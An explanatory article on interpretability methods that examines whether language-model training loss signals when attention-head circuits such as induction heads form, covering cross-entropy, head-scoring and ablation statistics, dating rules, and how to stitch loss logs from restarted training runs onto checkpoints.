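# Training Loss and the Appearance of Attention-Head Circuits in Language Models

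## What the loss measures and what it means for a circuit to appear

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it by running batches of text through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. The training loss measures how far off the predictions were on the current batch. Over a long run, it usually falls along a smooth, slowly flattening curve.

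Changes inside the model can be much less smooth than the loss curve. Researchers have found small sets of components in trained networks, called circuits, that together carry out a recognisable computation. Some circuits go from absent to working within a short stretch of training. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the same text. How much a smooth loss curve can show about such a change depends on what the loss averages over and on what counts as a circuit appearing.

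### Cross-entropy, in training and on held-out text

The standard loss for language models is cross-entropy. For a batch of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.

If a model gives the three tokens in a batch probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 4.61, and the average is 2.23 nats per token. Raising $e$ to that power gives the perplexity, here about 9.3, so the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among about nine tokens each time. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a loss of about 10.8 nats, which is roughly where training starts.

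Training batches often hold millions of tokens. If a new mechanism raised the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.5 at one position in a thousand, the average loss would drop by about 0.004 nats.

Held-out loss is the same quantity on a fixed set of text that the developers keep out of training. In much of machine learning, it can differ greatly from the training loss. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) gives an example from two small image-classification datasets, where training with small batches ended with the highest training loss and the lowest test loss. Language models mostly avoid this problem because their developers usually go through the data only once. As Aitchison (2024) explains in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, the loss on a batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text from the same source if the batch is independent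 of the current weights. This condition holds in a single pass because the model makes its predictions on each batch before any update has used that batch. On a second pass, the text has already influenced the weights, so the training loss underestimates the loss on new text.

How well training loss stands in for held-out loss depends on how often the data repeat. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a model with 8.7 billion parameters (weights) trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Because both figures are held-out losses, the comparison doesn't show how far the training loss had fallen below them. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes a run with much more repetition, 32 passes over a Korean web corpus of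 7.4 million tokens. The held-out loss of the smaller of two models reached its minimum of 4.97 nats after about five passes, then climbed to 7.80. These figures come from one random seed, but a rise of 2.8 nats is hard to attribute to chance. The logged training loss is therefore a fair stand-in for held-out loss in a single-pass run, apart from noise between batches, but not in a run with many passes.

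### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

At each training step, the model processes one batch and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, makes one update. Researchers measure progress in either steps or tokens processed, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing models. The table gives approximate figures for the three open models that *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed through training. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all their weights on every token, while OLMoE 1B-7B has seven billion parameters and uses about one billion of them for each token.

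| Model | Tokens per step | First public checkpoint after the random start | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2.1 million | step 1 (2 million tokens) | step 143,000 (300 billion tokens) |
| OLMo 1B | 2.1 million | step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) | step 1,454,000 (3,048 billion tokens) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.2 million | step 5,000 (20 billion tokens) | step 1,223,842 (5,117 billion tokens) |

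Step 5,000 corresponds to 10 billion tokens in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. The number of tokens per step can also change within a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) trained OLMo models with a batch size that doubled at several points, so later steps covered more tokens than earlier ones.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at a known training step. Every step produces new weights, but developers keep only a few sets. The Pythia project released 154 checkpoints for each model over a run of 143,000 steps, which is more than is usual in the field. OLMoE has no public checkpoint from its first 20 billion tokens, so if a circuit is present by the end of that stretch, outside researchers can't tell when it appeared.

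### What an attention head does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text, and each of its layers reads from these vectors and adds to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes this set of vectors (the "residual stream") as a shared communication channel between the components. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. A layer typically has several, working in parallel.

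A head performs two operations. It looks somewhere, and it copies something from there. For the looking, the head computes a query vector $q_t$ at the current position $t$ and a key vector $k_s$ at every position $s$ up to and including it. The better a query matches a key, the more attention that position gets:

$$a_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_t = W_O\sum_{s\le t} a_{t,s}\,v_s$$

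Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. The second formula describes the copying: the head takes a value vector $v_s$ from each position, mixes them in proportion to the attention weights, and passes the mixture through an output matrix $W_O$ into the running vector at position $t$. Researchers call the looking part the QK circuit, for query and key, and the copying part the OV circuit, for output and value. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that the looking part is easy to inspect, because anyone can plot an attention pattern, while the contents of the value vectors are opaque. For this reason, much of what researchers report about heads concerns where they look.

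### The induction circuit

In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, made up of some components and the connections that carry information between them. The induction circuit needs only two attention heads in different layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe its function as the pattern A B … A → B. If a text contains the name "Greta Lindqvist", with each name a single token, and "Greta" appears again some sentences later, the circuit predicts "Lindqvist" as the next token.

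1. At the position of "Lindqvist", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back, to "Greta", and copies information about that token forward. The running vector at "Lindqvist" now carries a mark to the effect that "Greta" came just before.
2. At the second "Greta", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches keys with the mark "Greta came just before". The best match is the position of "Lindqvist", so most of the attention goes there.
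3. The induction head copies the identity of "Lindqvist" to the current position, which raises the probability of "Lindqvist" as the next token.

One head has to leave the mark in an earlier layer before another head can search for it. A one-layer transformer has no later layer for the second head, and Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never formed in their ordinary one-layer models.

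The procedure works for any tokens A and B, even in nonsense text, so researchers can define an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the probability of that token coming next (copying). In ordinary text, the circuit lowers the loss wherever a passage repeats itself, but raises it a little where a familiar word gets a new continuation, for instance when the second Greta has a different surname.

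Several other kinds of head turn up in studies of training:

- An attention sink is a head's habit of placing most of its attention on the first token whatever the text says, a habit that *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found even in small models and on random tokens.
- Duplicate-token heads attend from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, which Xu treats as one ingredient of induction.
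- Retrieval heads fetch a relevant piece of information from far back in a long text and copy it into the model's answer.
- Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates by examples, and according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) they emerge later in training and in deeper layers than induction heads, with some of them starting out as induction heads.

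### What counts as appearing

Every attention head is present at step zero with random weights. A circuit "appears" when training has changed those weights enough for the heads to do the circuit's job, by some stated measure. Olsson and colleagues report that their measurements form a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance, so researchers have to choose a cutoff.

The date when a circuit appears depends on whether researchers measure what a head attends to or what the model loses without it, so a date means little unless the measure is given. Researchers measure the loss by ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component and seeing what breaks. The two measures can give very different answers. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) found that by about 2 billion tokens, in both Pythia and OLMo, removing the heads that later become attention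 sinks already did damage, although their characteristic attention pattern was still far from formed. In OLMoE the pattern became six times sharper between 419 and 838 billion tokens, while the damage from removal hardly changed. A pattern can also form before any function is detected. At step 512 Pythia already had strongly selective previous-token heads, but the tests could detect no function for them. The paper does not explain this last case, and it did not check in OLMo or OLMoE whether other kinds of head also start to matter before their patterns form.

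### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that the loss predicts a circuit can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the loss curve and the circuit change at the same time. Olsson and colleagues report this for induction heads, which formed in the same early window as a small bump in the loss curve. If the link is reliable, someone with only the loss log can tell afterward when the circuit formed. But Barez and colleagues warn that most transitions are too small to show up in the average loss, so a smooth stretch of the curve is no evidence that nothing formed during it.

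For the loss to give warning of a circuit, some feature of it has to appear before the circuit does, early enough for a person watching the run to act. The evidence for such warnings is thin. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all demonstrations of early warning are retrospective. Researchers analyse the finished mechanism, find a signal that tracks it, and then measure that signal in the saved checkpoints. Most examples in their survey also concern internal signals that come before a change in behaviour, such as circuits for recalling facts that form while measured factual knowledge is on a plateau. A warning from the loss would have to work the other way, with a change in an average measure of the model's behaviour coming before an internal change.

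The remaining claim is that the circuit is present once the loss has fallen to a certain value. This would probably be the most useful of the three if it held, because developers could then forecast the circuit before a run begins. They can already forecast the loss using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate loss to model size and amount of data. But there are reasons to doubt the claim, and at best the threshold would hold for one architecture on one kind of data. Loss in nats per token depends on the text and on how the model's vocabulary splits it into tokens, so a threshold from one model may not carry over to another. The loss of a one-layer model also falls, but no induction heads form. Barez and colleagues note, in a discussion of the geometry of neural networks, that two models with similar loss can differ substantially in their effective complexity.

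The link between loss and circuits matters partly for safety. Olsson and colleagues worry that an undesired behaviour could emerge as abruptly as induction heads do, in which case testing a checkpoint from halfway through training offers limited assurance about the finished model. The link also matters because circuits take more work to track than the loss. Training already computes the loss at every step, while looking inside the model requires saved weights and a test for each head. To compare three models, Xu ran 30 separate analyses, each on 2,000 artificial sequences of 256 tokens. Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 ablations of single heads across 34 models, but had only about 15 points in training to work with for their large models.

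## How the step at which a circuit forms is measured

Researchers date a circuit's formation by computing a quantity at every saved checkpoint and using a rule to pick a single step from the resulting series. The choice of either the quantity or the rule can change the date severalfold, measured in training tokens, which matters a lot when comparing the date with the loss curve.

### Where a head looks

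The prefix-matching score, which Olsson and colleagues introduced, puts a number on the repeated-sequence test for induction heads. For a random sequence of $n$ tokens followed by an exact copy, and a head with attention weights $a$, it is

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

The token at position $i$ first occurred at $i-n$, so $i-n+1$ is the position of the token that followed that first occurrence. The score lies between 0 and 1. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) used sequences of up to 50 tokens and tracked the best-scoring head in each model. It also simulated random attention to find how high a head could score by chance. A head must score 0.72 to be significant at the 1% level with a context of four tokens, and 0.16 with sixteen.

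Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses a ratio called selectivity. Each test sequence contains a pair A B once among random filler and ends with a second A, and the target for induction is the position of B:

$$\mathrm{sel} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the sequence and $k$ is the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, this formula can't exceed 255, yet Xu reports values in the millions for some previous-token heads. The denominator is therefore probably the head's actual average attention to the other positions. If so, a selectivity of 50 means that about 16% of the head's attention goes to the target, and a ratio can be enormous just because the head gives the other positions almost no attention.

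Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50, and as part of the previous-token circuit if it is at least 100. The threshold for sorting heads into types is 30. The threshold of 50 comes from Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it reduced induction accuracy to zero. When Xu later checked it in the three larger models, the heads above 50 accounted for the whole effect of removal in OLMoE, 95% of it in OLMo and 94% in Pythia 1B, where the full circuit seems to have six heads rather than three. These percentages are less precise than they look because the models complete the artificial pattern correctly in only 1% to 5% of the 2,000 test sequences. In OLMo, the whole effect is about 20 correct answers.

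To see how high selectivity gets by chance, Xu also measured attention to a randomly chosen position, with 500 draws at each of five Pythia 1B checkpoints. The 99th percentile of these null values stayed between 1.45 and 2.08 from step 1,000 to the end of training, so the same threshold can be used for the whole run. But the highest null value (up to 767) exceeded the selectivity of the strongest induction head at three of the five checkpoints, so one head with a high ratio is weak evidence by itself.

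### What a head puts out

A head can look at the right token and still fail to copy it. Logit attribution measures the copying. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $o_t$ is a head's output at position $t$ and $U$ is the matrix that converts the running vector into logits, the head's direct contribution to all the logits is

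$$c_t = o_t\,U$$

Aoyama and colleagues subtract the mean from these contributions, keep only the positive values, and compare the correct token's contribution with those of the other tokens in the test sequence. The measure leaves out what later layers do with the head's output. In their models, it correlated highly with prefix matching.

They also tracked the whole model's accuracy on the repeated sequence and the average rank of the correct token. Accuracy tends to rise last. A model that moves the correct token from last place among 50,257 to second has made nearly all the possible improvement in rank, but its accuracy is still zero.

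The participation ratio needs no guess about the head's job. Xu collects a head's output at the final position of all 2,000 sequences into a matrix, computes the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$, and takes

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The participation ratio is roughly the number of independent directions that a head's outputs span. A head that writes the same vector regardless of the text has a ratio of 1, and a head that copies many different tokens has a high one. The formula doesn't include a target position, so the ratio can't distinguish an induction head from any other head whose output depends on the text. The ratio can also be high before training. In Pythia models, heads in the first layer start at about 60 with random weights and end between 2 and 30.

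### Removing heads and comparing with random ones

None of these scores establishes that the model relies on a head. For that, researchers use ablation. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* Xu sets the outputs of the chosen heads to zero, then does the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, also by Xu, turns the comparison into a score:

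$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{chosen}} - \mathrm{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in loss or accuracy after removal. A positive $z$ for loss or a negative $z$ for accuracy means that removing the chosen heads did more damage than removing random ones.

The mean and standard deviation in that paper come from only five random sets. If the effects of random sets are normally distributed, $z$ must reach about 3 in either direction to pass a conventional 5% test, but the paper's informal minimum is 1.8. A set with nothing special about it would also do more damage than all five random sets one time in six, so that result is not decisive either.

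A large $z$ also does not necessarily mean a large effect. Removing ten heads from OLMo on ordinary text raised the loss by 1.44 nats, and the $z$ was 36 because the random removals all had nearly the same small effect. Removing five heads on the artificial sequences raised the loss more, by 1.85 nats, but the $z$ was only 1.8.

Controls from the same layer have their own weakness in the first two layers, where removing almost anything can harm performance. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, drew ten random sets of heads per test. In OLMo, on a task of continuing series such as days of the week, removing five selected heads reduced accuracy by 81 percentage points, while removing five random heads from the same layer reduced it by 58 points on average.

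Even a clean ablation result shows only that the model needs a head at that checkpoint, not that the circuit's formation gave the model the ability, as Barez and colleagues point out. Different causal methods can also give different results. *Ghost Heads Across Training*, a study of the model OLMo-3-7B, used two forms of activation patching, which transplants a component's activity from one run of the model into another. One form (greedy) measures the effect on the model's top answer, and the other (distributional) measures the effect on its probabilities over all answers. The two forms gave similar results for most components, but some heads had a large effect on the top answer and almost none on the distribution. These heads were most prominent just after the training objective changed. Because cross-entropy depends on the probabilities, such a head could affect the model's answers while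 barely changing the loss.

### From a series to a date

Several rules can turn the same rising curve into different dates. Suppose a head's score climbs along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, with $t$ in billions of tokens:

$$s(t) = \frac{S}{1+e^{-(t-2.0)/0.3}}$$

| Rule | Date on this curve (billion tokens) |
|---|---|
| First knot: fit three straight pieces and take the joint between the first two | about 1.2 |
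| First crossing of a threshold set at 10% of the final level | 1.3 |
| Largest acceleration: the peak of the second derivative | 1.6 |
| Midpoint: the score reaches half its final level | 2.0 |
| Sharpest slope: the peak of the first derivative | 2.0 |

Aoyama and colleagues use the first knot and note that earlier work used the sharpest slope or a threshold crossing. Xu also uses a threshold crossing. A threshold crossing can be detected during training, but the midpoint can only be found afterward because it depends on the score's final level. Acceleration is very sensitive to noise and requires at least three closely spaced checkpoints. Redrawing the curve with a logarithmic token axis can change the step at which the knot, steepest slope and peak acceleration occur, but not the step at which the score crosses a threshold or its midpoint.

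The choice of score can matter as much as the rule. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for each of their scores that predicts the first knot, where the score starts to rise, from batch size and context length. For batches of 16 sequences and contexts of 128 tokens, the formulas give about step 10,000 for prefix matching and step 48,000 for recall accuracy. For Pythia's much larger batches and contexts, they give about steps 410 and 450. So the delay between the head and the behaviour in one training set-up is a poor guide to the delay in another.

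Whatever the rule, scores are measured only at saved checkpoints. If a score is below the threshold at one checkpoint and above it at the next, the circuit crossed the threshold somewhere between the two. Fitting a curve can give a single step within that interval, but the result depends on the curve's assumed shape. Aoyama and colleagues narrowed the intervals by saving 30 checkpoints within the first billion tokens. They also repeated six of their set-ups with three random seeds and got closely matching dates.

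### One head in Pythia 1B

The head that Xu labels L4·H4 (layer 4, head 4) has the highest induction selectivity in Pythia 1B at the end of training. Estimates of the step at which it formed can differ widely.

| Step | Tokens (billions) | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
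| 10,000 | 21 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The head changed between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens as measured by participation ratio, and became an induction head between 1.07 and 6.3 billion as measured by selectivity with a threshold of 50. Xu describes the first change as coming about 12 times earlier in tokens, which is the ratio of the intervals' upper ends, 6.3 and 0.54. The intervals are consistent with any ratio from 2 to 47. The change in participation ratio did come first for this head, since its interval ends before the other begins.

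The meaning of the early jump is less clear. At 0.54 billion tokens the head's output already varied a lot with the text, but the head gave the induction target less attention than it gave an average position. The participation ratio then halved before it rose again. The first jump may well reflect some other function the head performed for a while, rather than an early stage of induction. Xu found the participation ratio elevated at or before the selectivity date in all ten final induction heads sampled across the three models. The pattern is consistent, but "elevated" has no fixed cutoff here and Xu picked the heads by how they ended up.

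The selectivity date depends heavily on the threshold. At 1.07 billion tokens, selectivity was 3.9, far below the threshold of 50 but already above the null level of about 2. Setting the threshold at the null level moves the date to between 0.54 and 1.07 billion tokens. The prefix-matching formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives a date within that range, 0.86 billion, for Pythia's training set-up. The apparent conflict between a date below 1 billion and a date of 6 billion therefore comes mostly from the choice of threshold and the spacing of checkpoints. Xu's own null test narrows the difference further, because some head in Pythia 1B already had an induction selectivity of 125 at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Xu doesn't identify the head, but if it was L4·H4, its selectivity passed 50 between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, a span of about 500 steps.

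### When the pattern and the causal role disagree

Attention patterns and ablation can also give dates in opposite orders, as they did in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* for the heads that later became attention sinks and the early previous-token heads. The table gives the scores for those cases, with heads grouped by their type in the finished model.

| Checkpoint | Heads removed | Selectivity at the time | $z$, accuracy | $z$, loss |
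|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, step 256 | future attention sinks | 1.0 | +0.9 | −1.8 |
| Pythia 1B, step 512 | previous-token heads | 74 | +1.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B, step 1,000 | future attention sinks | 3.1 | −1.9 | +2.6 |
| Pythia 1B, step 3,000 | future attention sinks | 8.7 | −8.0 | +3.5 |
| OLMo 1B, step 1,000 | future attention sinks | 0.6 | −6.1 | +0.4 |

The selectivity of 0.6 in OLMo means that the future sinks gave the first token less attention than an average position. In Pythia at step 512, removing the previous-token heads left the loss lower than random removals did. The paper gives only $z$ scores for these checkpoints, not the raw changes, so it is impossible to tell whether the loss fell or just rose less.

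The mismatch is probably real in at least some of these cases, but the evidence for each is weak. In Pythia, both scores are below 3 at step 1,000, so the evidence that the future sinks play an early role is solid only from step 3,000, or 6 billion tokens. The OLMo result has a problem with its controls, because about four fifths of the model's 256 heads end up as sinks, leaving too few others to make random sets of the same size. Xu must have removed a smaller set of heads or drawn the controls differently, but the paper doesn't give the size of the set.

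The paper takes the damage in OLMo as a sign that the sinks' function came before their attention pattern, but the same heads could have been doing something else at step 1,000. Setting a head's output to zero also removes any constant amount it adds to every position, and later layers may have come to depend on that constant. Replacing the output with its average would keep the constant, but Xu did not try this in that paper.

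*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* gives stronger evidence that a head can show an attention pattern without performing the function it suggests, because the models it tests are good at the task. Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", Pythia 1B's top answer is the right name 90% of the time. Some of its late heads attend strongly to that name, which suggests that they copy it. But when Xu removed the five strongest of these heads, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, compared with an average rise of 3 points when random heads were removed. Removing the previous-token circuit lowered accuracy by 82 points. The test used the finished model, so it helps show how reliable a pattern is as evidence of function, but it doesn't measure when a circuit forms.

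Four of the works behind these results are preprints by one author. They largely share three models, each from a single training run, and much of the same test material, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The preprints also contain small errors. In the study of the three models, one table shows a third of Pythia's final induction circuit in place at 0.5 billion tokens, but the text puts the first head over the threshold at about 6 billion. The code is public, so the results are easy to check. For now, the broad claim that an attention pattern and a causal role don't always occur together deserves more confidence than any particular $z$ score or estimate of when a circuit forms.

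### Which measure suits which question about loss

The prefix-matching score of the best head is a good measure for testing the claim that the loss curve and the circuit change together, provided there are many early checkpoints. The same rule should be used to date the change in both curves. If two curves were both identical to the S-shaped curve above, dating one by its knot and the other by its steepest point would create a gap of 0.8 billion tokens between them.

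To test whether the loss gives warning of a circuit, researchers need the earliest defensible date for the circuit, because a late threshold makes almost any feature of the loss seem to predict it. A threshold just above the null level, or the average rank of the correct token, is therefore better than accuracy for this purpose. The loss feature should come before the lower end of the interval in which the circuit is estimated to form. The participation ratio is useful for finding heads that change early, but not for dating induction specifically.

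Ablation is the right tool for finding out how much of the loss depends on a circuit, since it can give an answer in nats. The test should use ordinary held-out text and report the raw change alongside the $z$ score. The logit of the correct token is a poor measure for this purpose, although *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* recommends relying on it first. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a fall in one logit doesn't determine the change in loss. When Xu removed nine heads from Pythia 1B on ordinary text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.0 and accuracy dropped from 27.9% to 21.1%, while the loss rose by only 0.05 nats. The fall in accuracy suggests that the heads did matter, even though most of the change in the logit didn't affect the loss.

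Any of the head scores can be used to test a claim that a circuit appears at a certain loss, but the result should include the loss at both ends of the interval. For L4·H4 with a threshold of 50, the interval runs from step 512 to step 3,000, and the loss is usually still falling fast that early in training.

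## How loss logs from restarted runs are joined and laid over checkpoints

To compare a circuit's formation with the loss, researchers need the loss as one series on the same axis as the checkpoints. But the published record of a long training run is usually a restart chain, a sequence of separately logged jobs that each resumed from an earlier job's checkpoint. Joining the logs incorrectly can shift a feature of the loss curve by thousands of steps or create one that never occurred in training.

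### Why one run leaves many logs

Shared computing clusters usually cap how long a job can run, and training a large model can take weeks or months. Machines also fail. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, a 2026 study that trained language models on rented graphics cards, reports losing one job when a hosting company's machine stopped without warning. It also reports that all the study's machines froze when the account ran out of money.

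When the loss jumps and doesn't recover, developers may also deliberately reload a checkpoint from before the jump and continue from there. Other restarts are planned, for example to switch to better data or to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Lowering it towards the end of training (a "cooldown" or "annealing") usually makes the loss drop quickly.

When a job resumes from a step that the previous job had already passed, the two loss logs overlap. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model whose checkpoint at step 3,009 was corrupted, so the next job resumed from step 2,909. Both logs cover the hundred steps in between. The first job's version of those steps is an abandoned branch because no later weights descend from it.

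Logging software can make this worse. Many developers send their metrics to Weights & Biases (W&B), a service that stores and plots them. Its tutorial *How to handle training divergences with our new rewind feature* shows the problem with a ten-step run that goes back to step 5 and resumes. The chart places the new values from step 10 onward because the ordinary "resume" option can't write to steps that already have data. After several such rollbacks, the chart's step numbers are too high by the total number of repeated steps.

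The rewind feature fixes the numbering by starting a new stretch of history at the chosen step. The old data are kept but no longer appear in the main curve. In the tutorial's last example, the final curve is smooth although the loss had exploded during training. Anyone looking for a bump near a circuit's formation would miss one in the discarded stretch unless they knew that stretch existed. Saved files also stay attached to the run that produced them, so a checkpoint from an abandoned branch can still look like part of the model's history. The Kempner Institute's *Reproducing W&B Runs*, a Harvard handbook page, notes that W&B generally recommends "forking" instead, which starts a separate run at the chosen step and leaves the original unchanged.

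*AutoRL* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, plots some of its results along the retained branch and others against all completed steps, including repeated ones. The second axis is useful for measuring how much computing a project used. The retained branch is the right axis for overlaying loss and circuits, because a checkpoint's weights reflect only the updates that led to it.

A restart can also change the training itself. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a speech recognition project, warns that two jobs of 20,000 steps generally aren't equivalent to one of 40,000. The second job may restore the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the position in the data differently, so a jump in the loss at a join could reflect a real change in training. If the second job restarts from the beginning of the data, its training loss will also be a little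 below the held-out loss, as on any second pass.

### The log of OLMo-7B-Twin-2T

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained two versions of its first OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. The charts in the public report on the second, *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T*, use data from 24 logged runs. The report also mentions "fast spikes" in the loss, which Ai2 now blames on a bad random initialisation. Ai2 kept the run going because the loss always recovered, so most of the restarts probably weren't rewinds to earlier checkpoints. The file paths point to the Finnish supercomputer LUMI and contain what look like job numbers, which would fit restarts caused by a cluster's limit on job length.

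One of the 24 entries, run 024 in Ai2's *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* (2024), shows how easily such a log can be misread. It lists a start time of 6 February 2024, a running time of 20 minutes, 64 processor cores and no graphics card. No such machine could train a 7-billion-parameter model on nearly 2 trillion tokens in 20 minutes, so these details must describe the computer that uploaded the log. That computer ran a script called combine_wandb_runs.py.

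Ai2 (2024) left the script's description blank in its public job record, which dates from 2 February 2024 and lists 105 versions. The script's function therefore has to be inferred from its name and output. It evidently copied the settings and metrics of existing logs into a new run with a tidy name, and probably merged several logs into one. If it did merge logs, there may have been more than 24 original jobs. Neither the record nor the run page shows whether the script removed overlapping steps, so anyone using the data should check for duplicates.

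The copied settings are more useful than the dates because a chain of jobs can be rebuilt by matching each job's load path to the name of an earlier job. The original job, whose name appears to be 5375378, loaded a checkpoint called "latest" from a directory named 5307103. The "latest" label moves whenever a job saves a new checkpoint, so it identifies the parent job but not the step. The point where the two logs join has to be taken from the lowest token count in the child's log.

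Run 024 ends at 1,912,841,699,328 tokens, about 87 billion short of the 2 trillion in its settings. Another segment may have continued from there, or the numbering may not follow the order of training, so the segment with the highest number may not contain the end of the run.

Ai2's log for a later model, *OLMo-1.7-7B-anneal* (2024), covers a planned final stretch of training that started from step 477,000 of an earlier run, at about 2 trillion tokens. Its token counter had restarted and reads 54,664,364,032, so a plot that uses the raw counter would show the end of training near the beginning.

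### From segments to an overlay

Some researchers already apply rules like the ones below to large collections of logs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can forecast 682 training runs from the first fifth of each. The study grouped runs that resume or branch from one another into "lineage components" and excluded logs with duplicated history. The procedure for a single model is as follows.

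1. **Collect every segment.** Download the metrics, the settings and the list of checkpoints, and keep a local copy. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes a run that W&B's service no longer returns. Only 74 loss values survive from after step 19,000, and the longest gap runs from step 24,710 to step 33,000.
2. **Key the rows by optimiser step or cumulative tokens.** W&B's own row counter and the time of day are unreliable keys. Tokens are safer than steps if the batch size changed. Where a counter restarted, add the parent's count at the checkpoint that the child loaded.
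3. **Trace each released checkpoint to its branch.** File names can mislead here, because a resumed job may reuse them. This happened in some of the control runs in *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, and the researchers recovered the order from the step number stored inside each checkpoint. Ai2 saves the settings and training state with its original OLMo checkpoints, as the older instructions for Ai2's *OLMo* explain, which makes the same check possible.
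4. **Drop the superseded rows.** If a child loaded step $s$, remove the parent's rows after $s$ from the main curve, but keep them in a separate file. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) dropped the abandoned steps 91 to 116 of a run. It also kept a repeated test of the step-90 checkpoint as evidence of measurement noise: the model passed 428 of 542 items the first time and 426 the second.
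5. **Separate cross-entropy from other loss terms.** Training code often adds penalties to the quantity that the optimiser minimises. The z-loss, for example, discourages very large logits, and mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE usually have a term that spreads tokens evenly among their experts. A change in the weight of a penalty can move the total loss while the predictions stay the same.
6. **Convert the units,** and do so before any averaging.
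7. **Smooth as little as possible,** with the raw values visible behind the smoothed curve.
8. **Mark restarts and schedule changes** with vertical lines, including changes of data, batch size and learning rate.
9. **Plot each circuit date as an interval** rather than a single step. By Xu's threshold, OLMo 1B first had three induction heads somewhere between 10 and 23 billion tokens. OLMoE's interval runs from the start of training to its first public checkpoint at 20 billion.

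### Nats, perplexity and tokens

The summary of run 024 gives a loss of 2.0855 and a perplexity of 8.0488. The two agree, because

$$e^{2.0855} \approx 8.0488$$

This also confirms that the logged loss is plain cross-entropy in nats. If the exponential of a logged loss doesn't match the logged perplexity, the loss probably includes a penalty or uses another unit. A loss of 2.0855 nats per token is $2.0855/\ln 2 \approx 3.01$ bits per token.

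Averaging perplexities gives too much weight to spikes. The mean of 8, 8, 8 and 200,000 is about 50,000, but converting the values to nats, averaging them and converting back gives about 100. The perplexity chart in Ai2's report on the Twin run has a linear vertical axis that extends to 200,000, so a fall from 10 to 8 late in training is invisible.

The Twin run used batches of 2,048 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or 4,194,304 tokens a step. The position of its last row is therefore

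$$\frac{1{,}912{,}841{,}699{,}328}{4{,}194{,}304} = 456{,}057 \text{ steps}$$

The division leaves no remainder, which is a good sign that the batch size is right and stayed constant. A remainder would suggest that the batch size changed, a counter restarted, or the assumed sequence length was wrong.

Printed token labels need the same check. Xu's list of Pythia checkpoints gives 67 million tokens for step 64. At 2,097,152 tokens a step, the correct figure is 134 million, which Xu uses elsewhere in the same paper. The list also gives 8.4 million tokens for step 8, but that is the count for step 4. Here the step number may be the mistake, since Xu also measures head L4·H4 at 8 million tokens.

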